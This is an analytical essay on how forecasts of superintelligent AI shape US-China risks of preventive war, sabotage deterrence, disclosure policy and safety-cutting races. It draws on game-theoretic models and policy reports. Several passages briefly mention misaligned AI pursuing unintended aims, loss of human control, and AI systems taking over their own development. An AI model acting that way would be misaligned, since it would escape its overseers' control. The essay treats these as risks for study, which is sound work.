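Rendall and colleagues suggest that disbelief in superintelligent AI may reduce the risk of preventive war. Leaders have no experience of such AI and little concrete evidence that it is coming, so they are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. The danger would grow if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly in an intelligence explosion, with each generation quickly building a better one. Leaders might then accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

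Disbelief keeps the average forecast above the strike threshold, but it can end suddenly. Suppose leaders put the chance of a decisive shift at 5%, then see evidence that is 20 times as likely if the shift is real as if it isn't. Their estimate should rise to about 51%. In step six, if war would cost each side 1, China's leaders had a reason to fight once they put that chance above 43%. A government that had taken the possibility seriously for years could have used the time to negotiate limits, but one that changed its mind overnight would have few options ready.

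It also matters which governments doubt that a shift is coming. If neither expects one, neither has a reason to fight over it. But if only the rising state doubts it, the two may fight a war that a shared forecast would have prevented, as in step five.

The "triple risk" in the title of Rendall and colleagues' paper consists of being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war, and losing control of AI. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence are less likely to start a war, but they could also underestimate the risk of losing control. Rendall and colleagues urge the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem determined to run.

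A forecast that AI may escape human control affects rivals differently from a forecast that AI will make one of them dominant, because losing control would harm both. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the US-China race as a game. If the countries play only once, each does best by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, although cooperation would produce the most growth. Root then adds risks that build up over time and could create conditions for cooperation. These include misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

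An adviser who tells leaders only how much power AI could bring therefore leaves out one of the better reasons to settle, the fear of losing control of AI. But that fear does not always favour peace, because a government might sabotage a rival it considered reckless even if it did not fear being dominated.

### Deterrence that depends on seeing the shift coming

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if a state makes a bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will disable the project, and that a state which expects this will not make the bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalate to open attacks on data centres. This deterrence works only if governments take the coming shift in power seriously, because a government that considers superintelligence a fantasy has no reason to make such threats.

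The threatening state must believe it would lose a great deal if its rival succeeded. IAPS describes a strong version of this belief, in which China expects to be "near-totally disempowered" if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Either the Communist Party would lose power, or China would no longer be a great power. IAPS notes that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap between the two countries' systems. If Chinese systems stay nearly as good, China has little reason to sabotage American ones.

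Belief is only the first requirement, because the rival also has to notice the bid in time, be willing to act, and succeed. In the investment game from step three, the target gave up its programme only if the chance of being stopped was above 75%. Suppose sabotage would only put the target back where it started, and each of these three further requirements has a 90% chance of being met. The chance of being stopped is then 73%, so the target goes ahead and deterrence fails, even though each part of it is quite reliable.

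Critics doubt that the parts are that reliable. Step three covered the objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* about credibility, poor intelligence and the lack of an obvious threshold for attack. The paper adds that the threat is especially unlikely to deter a side that can race to superintelligence first. Such a side has a reason to speed up and hide its progress, as in step four. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a programme.

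Retaliation in kind may not deter the saboteur either. A state that is behind in the race has a weaker AI industry to lose, so Mueller suggests it might gladly accept damage to its own industry in exchange for damaging its opponent's stronger one. That makes its threat of sabotage more believable, but it also means the leading state can't easily prevent an attack based on a false alarm.

The proposal partly addresses credibility. Its first responses are covert, and a saboteur could corrupt one crucial training run instead of destroying hundreds of buildings. Corrupting one run helps less if the developer can restart from a saved copy, or if several companies are close behind the leader.

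According to an interview published by Lawfare, AI systems acquire different dangerous abilities at different times, so treating AGI as all or nothing can mislead. A system might reach expert level in virology or cyberattacks while still being poor at other tasks. Governments could therefore set limits on particular abilities without an agreed threshold for AGI. But each limit would give them another test result to argue about, and a country could become much stronger without crossing any of them.

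Several researchers who study preventive attack prefer to make AI projects harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They do not intend the strategy to win the race or to slow it down. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* similarly recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres if the route to AGI depends on very large ones.

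Resilience can discourage sabotage whether the attacker's forecast is clear or vague. In step six, covert sabotage that was certain to work was worthwhile if it prevented a fall of more than about 6 percentage points. If resilience cut the chance of success to one in five, the fall would have to exceed about 28 points for sabotage to be worthwhile.

But resilience also weakens deterrence by sabotage. A rival that could no longer stop a programme by limited means might have to choose between accepting the shift and going to war. It might also attack before the new protection was ready (see step four). Protection is also expensive, so Mueller expects private companies to resist it unless someone convinces them they need it.

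### Planning to intervene while opening talks

*Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS report, assumes rather than predicts that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines how the United States and China would compete. It describes four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it alone, and both have it. It recommends the exercise, mentioned near the start, on when and how to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends that Washington track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

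Jacob Stokes of CNAS said at an online event that US agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. These could include military strikes on Chinese data centres.

Setting a standard of evidence in advance could make a mistaken strike less likely. In 2002 and 2007, officials argued about what confidence labels meant while leaders were already considering force. A government that had already decided what it needed to know would find it harder to treat a weak report as sufficient. Setting the standard might also show how weak the case for a strike was. Proof that China had AGI would not prove that China was about to dominate the United States, because a state might fail to turn AGI into power, as CNAS stresses.

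The standard would be hard to apply if the phases blurred together, as CNAS warns they might. Officials could see computing power grow and test scores rise without knowing whether China was on the verge of AGI, already had it, or was years away. They might then choose a threshold because they could measure it, even if it was only weakly related to military power.

Public planning also gives China information about American beliefs. A Chinese official who reads these recommendations learns that some experts in Washington think a Chinese AGI might justify a military strike. China could respond by hiding its data centres, protecting them, or preparing attacks of its own. CNAS finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not, and may never be, the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley. A plan to stop China from racing could help persuade it to race by leading Beijing to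 decide that AGI is more valuable than it had thought.

The same report recommends diplomacy. In May 2026 the two governments' leaders discussed AI at a meeting in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. CNAS thinks this has improved the prospects for AI diplomacy and wants the possible emergence of AGI on the agenda.

The dispute over clarity affects how the two sides should use the channel. If Kreps is right, they should exchange signs of progress so that neither has to guess. Brundage's proposals include advance notice of major model releases, joint research on AI safety and visits to each other's laboratories. Mueller would look for uses of AI that benefit both countries, because a government that gains something from the present situation has less reason to overturn it. By the test in step five, exchanging information can be enough if both sides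 expect a modest shift. If they expect a decisive one, they also need to negotiate limits on the shift, or penalties large enough to make promises believable.

Brundage points out that the United States and the Soviet Union developed nuclear hotlines only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how dangerous a miscalculation could be. If rival governments set up a similar channel before an AI crisis, one that received an alarming report about the other could ask the other about it before deciding whether to act.

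## Step seven: decide what to forecast, what to disclose and to whom

Given what Burdette and Demelash found, Clark thinks it is an open question whether to tell leaders about powerful AI, though Clark expects most people to say that not telling them would be crazy. An adviser who convinces a government that AGI will be decisive may give it a reason to strike. But if the adviser keeps quiet, the government may have no time to negotiate when it learns the same thing from someone else.

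Clark has since chosen to share his forecasts publicly. In May 2026 he put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later he said the best approach was to "give people a sense of what's coming", according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Both times he was talking about what AI will be able to do, and he did not say which country would gain from it.

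Washington would now find it hard to avoid the subject anyway. In September 2026 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Members of Congress also want more forecasts. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists a proposal to add progress towards AGI to the annual report on China's military. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would have the Pentagon's AI office monitor that progress continuously.

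The danger may also be small. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues describe six ways AI could contribute to a war but think it probably won't, according to a RAND newsletter. If they are right, advisers should give more weight to the harm of leaving leaders unprepared.

A government should decide which questions to ask before it decides whom to tell, because estimates leak and leaders sometimes publish them. It would do better to ask how much of the shift the rival's government could stop, how long a trailing state would need to catch up, and whether nuclear forces would survive than to ask only when AGI will arrive. A date alone can alarm leaders without showing them any alternative to a strike. Answers to the other questions could also alarm them, but would show what the two sides might bargain over.

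### Five ways to handle a forecast

| Option | When the earlier steps favour it | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Leaders are calm and have no other source | Leaders grow alarmed anyway, or treat the silence as suspicious |
| Full publication | Leaders are already alarmed, or the two sides can negotiate limits | Rivals hide or harden their programmes and propose no talks |
| Telling only one's own leaders | They lead the rising state and could offer compensation early | The rival reacts to preparations that nobody has explained to it |
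| Telling the rival | Only one side expects a modest shift, or threats could deter a larger one | The rival dismisses the evidence, or prepares its forces without asking for terms |
| Joint assessment | Both sides can verify a limit on the shift | Analysts can agree only on wording too vague to affect a decision |

Reassuring disclosures can cause war by making the rivals that stay quiet look more dangerous. Suppose the declining state in the running example faces one of 100 possible rivals, 50 of which have programmes that would lower its chance of winning to 0.2. It can't tell which, so it puts the chance at 50% for each and stays at peace. Now suppose that 25 of the 50 harmless rivals publish proof that they are harmless. Two thirds of the 75 that stay quiet are dangerous, which is above the threshold of about 64% at which the declining state attacks. It would attack any of the 75, so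 the chance of war is 75%, compared with zero if every rival stays quiet and 50% if every rival discloses everything.

Publishing a forecast in full informs every government, including those that were calm. Suppose the true chance of a shift is 60%, and that two countries would lose equally from it. One believes the chance is 70% and is about to strike, while the other believes it is 50% and is not. Without a forecast there is one war. A perfect public forecast prevents that war if the shift is not coming, but leads both countries to strike if it is, for an average of 1.2 wars. Telling only the alarmed country would reduce the average to 0.6, if the forecast stayed private.

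The United States has already arranged to inform its own leaders. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) set up a Pentagon committee to analyse the path towards AGI and assess whether adversaries are pursuing it. Its report is due by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part but may add a classified annex, so Beijing may have to guess at part of the forecast.

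The members named in the law all come from the defence establishment. The committee could consult the State Department before it reports, to reduce the risk of the unwarranted certainty Schub described.

Telling a rival about a coming shift can backfire if the rival believes the claim but draws a different conclusion from the one intended. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the United States would accept that it was far behind, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). The US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959, and the United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United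 States had more than 1,000. The paper suggests that credible evidence of Soviet strength might have prevented the race. But the Soviet Union was not ahead, so honest evidence would have shown its weakness.

A joint assessment gives both governments the same forecast, but if it predicts a large shift, they also need to agree on a limit (see step five). They could do so before the analysts start work, with the limit taking effect only if the assessment predicts a fall below the strike threshold. If its rival is already alarmed, the rising state has a clear reason to accept, because it would get 4.95 under the limit described in step two and only 3 from the war it otherwise faces.

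Such a deal needs precise terms. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that a credible pause in AI development would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. A conditional limit would have to specify the same things, and the government that expects to lose from the result will have reason to dispute it.

### A warning that comes only some of the time

A forecaster could also disclose part of what it knows under a rule that everyone understands. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) work out how much this can achieve, using the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts only if the chance is at least 50%. The judge therefore always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if there is a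 perfect one.

The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the investigation points to guilt for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this but still convicts all 60, because each has a 50% chance of being guilty. The judge's decision changes abruptly at 50%, much as the declining state's decision changes at its strike threshold.

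Suppose a forecaster wants only to prevent war. The declining state sees a 70% chance that its probability of winning will fall to 0.2 and a 30% chance that it will stay at 0.6. The forecaster will learn which is true. It never issues a warning if the probability will stay at 0.6, and it issues one in only about a quarter of the cases in which the probability will fall.

Out of 1,000 such situations, the fall is coming in 700, and the forecaster warns the declining state in 170 of those. The state strikes after each warning. In the 830 situations where it gets no warning, the fall is coming in 530, or 63.9%, which is just low enough for the state to prefer peace. The chance of war is therefore 17%.

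| Policy | Chance of war | Declining state's average result | Rising state's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 100% | 5 | 3 |
| Full disclosure | 70% | 5.6 | 3 |
| Warning in about a quarter of bad cases | 17% | 5 | 4.7 |

(The table assumes that the declining state gets the best terms available in any peace.)

Compared with silence, partial disclosure benefits the rising state greatly but the declining state not at all. The declining state would do better under full disclosure, so it has a strong reason to look for more information. If the declining state had not already been inclined to attack, the forecaster could have prevented war by saying nothing.

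### Why partial disclosure may not survive in practice

The forecaster has to follow the rule even when it would rather not. Each of the 170 warnings starts a war that the forecaster could prevent by staying quiet. But if the declining state expects the forecaster to stay quiet in those cases, it learns nothing from the absence of a warning, so it still sees a 70% chance of the fall and strikes.

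All rules of this kind share this weakness. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) proves that being bound to a rule has value exactly when the best rule involves chance. The warning rule involves chance because the forecaster treats identical bad cases differently.

Some institutions do bind themselves. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to medical researchers, who must register a trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider it. It is much harder to bind someone forecasting AI dominance in this way. Outsiders can check a rule about a quarter of cases only if there are many cases. There may be only one AI transition, so a rival that hears no warning can't tell whether the forecaster followed the rule or broke it.

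Arieli and Stewart (2025) show in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* that a sender can sometimes do as well without commitment as with it. The sender must always be able to run at least one experiment, and the receiver must have some response that the sender never prefers to the intended result. A strike would be such a response. If the declining state threatened to attack whenever an expected test result did not appear, the forecaster would have a reason to publish. But the forecaster would also need complete freedom to make its tests as vague or precise as necessary, and nobody has a test that measures how AI will affect the odds of a war.

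Political pressure could undo the scheme too. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models an official body that usually issues its own report but sometimes issues whatever message a leader chooses. In the example above, suppose the declining state suspects that leaders suppress one warning in ten. It would then expect only 153 of the 170 warnings to be issued and would put the chance of the fall after silence at 64.6% instead of 63.9%, so it would strike even without a warning. The forecaster could allow for this by warning in 27% of bad cases instead of 24%, but it would have to know how much suppression the declining state suspected.

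Other sources of information do more damage to the scheme. Suppose the declining state also has a spy whose reports are right 80% of the time. The forecaster's silence leaves the state so close to striking that one alarming report is enough. In 1,000 cases, it strikes after 170 warnings from the forecaster and, when the forecaster is silent, after 484 alarming reports from the spy, so the chance of war is 65%. With the spy alone, it would have been 62%, so a scheme that cut the risk to 17% without the spy now slightly increases it. The United States and China have many sources of information about each other's AI, including company announcements, satellite images and stolen documents.

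The last difficulty is whether a government should accept such a rule. In 530 of the 1,000 situations, the forecaster knows that the country is about to become much weaker and deliberately withholds this, which leaves the country no chance to strengthen its defences or demand better terms. Legislators who learned of the rule would probably abolish it, and the American law on AGI forecasts already requires publication of everything unclassified. The 17% figure is best read as a limit on what vagueness could achieve under ideal conditions.

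### When knowing a rival's progress makes development less safe

Disclosure can create danger even if nobody considers an attack. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and decides how much of it to sacrifice for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the less it sacrificed for safety, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how bad a rival's success would be for a team compared with a disaster.

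Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own team's. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, all capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues think the first is close to the position of AI researchers, who know their resources but not how hard the problem is. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

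| Setting | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, capability matters a lot | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Moderate enmity, capability matters little | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Each figure is the chance of a disaster. In the top row, enmity is at its maximum of 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2. In the bottom row, enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 0.5. Ignorance is safest in both rows. Public knowledge is worse than private knowledge in the top row because a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and they seldom win.

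The model assumes that the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by adding decisiveness, which is how reliably a small lead in performance leads to victory. Public knowledge then reduces competition between teams that learn they are far apart, but leads teams that learn they are close to cut corners on safety. In the case they plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge as long as a lead equal to a tenth of the performance given up for full safety gives less than about a 65% chance of winning. Above that, public knowledge is more dangerous.

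They illustrate this with historical races. The Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its progress by launching Sputnik in 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried to launch a satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to race. These examples fit the model only loosely, because they show how fast states reacted, while the model is about accidents.

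Both models measure the risk that someone develops a dangerous technology carelessly, not the risk of a preventive attack, which Emery-Xu and colleagues explicitly set aside. The two risks can move in opposite directions. News that American and Chinese AI programmes were almost level would make it less likely that either country would dominate the other, and so weaken the case for a strike, but it could also lead both to skip safety tests.

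Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to agree to slow down together. Emery-Xu and colleagues advise against hyping progress as rapid and certain, because teams that wrongly think a race is decisive will take needless risks.

### Assurances and evidence of activity

A forecaster who has to deliver alarming news can pair it with an assurance of the kind described in step five. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* goes further and proposes replacing threats with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. As step five showed, an assurance is easier to make credible while the rival still doubts the forecast.

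Suppose the rising state promises not to use its new strength to change the terms of peace. If it keeps the promise, peace is worth as much to the declining state as if the declining state's chance of winning a war had stayed at 0.6. If there is a 70% chance that this falls to 0.2, the declining state will not attack as long as it thinks the promise has at least a 9% chance of being kept. If the fall is certain, that minimum rises to 36%. If the declining state thinks the promise has a 20% chance of being kept, it will not attack unless the forecast probability of the fall exceeds 80%.

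A promise announced on the same day as an alarming forecast may look like an attempt to buy time. If breaking the promise carries no penalty, the declining state may decide that the chance of its being kept is even lower than one in five.

Governments and companies can also publish evidence of activity instead of predictions of dominance. This includes how many chips are running, how large the biggest training runs are and how much research AI systems do. *When AI builds itself* is a partial example. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its products and systems, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It warns that the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It describes three possible futures, in which progress stalls, progress continues with people in charge,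 or AI systems take over development and build their own successors, but it does not forecast which country would become dominant.

Evidence like this is less likely to push a government over the threshold, because it is about what AI can do rather than its military effects, which mattered much more in step six. For the same reason, evidence of activity can do little to reassure a government that already expects those effects.

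Rivals also need to see activity to deter a programme or enforce a limit, but it is hard to verify. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. A company also chooses which figures to release, and may want to impress investors or encourage regulation. Rivals would learn more from figures that both countries collected in the same way and let inspectors check.

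Regular figures would show each side how close the other was, and in a decisive race that information leads states to cut corners. Publishing the figures several months late would reduce this effect, but it would also give a state that broke an agreement a head start of several months. The delay would therefore have to be shorter than the time that state would need to gain a decisive lead.
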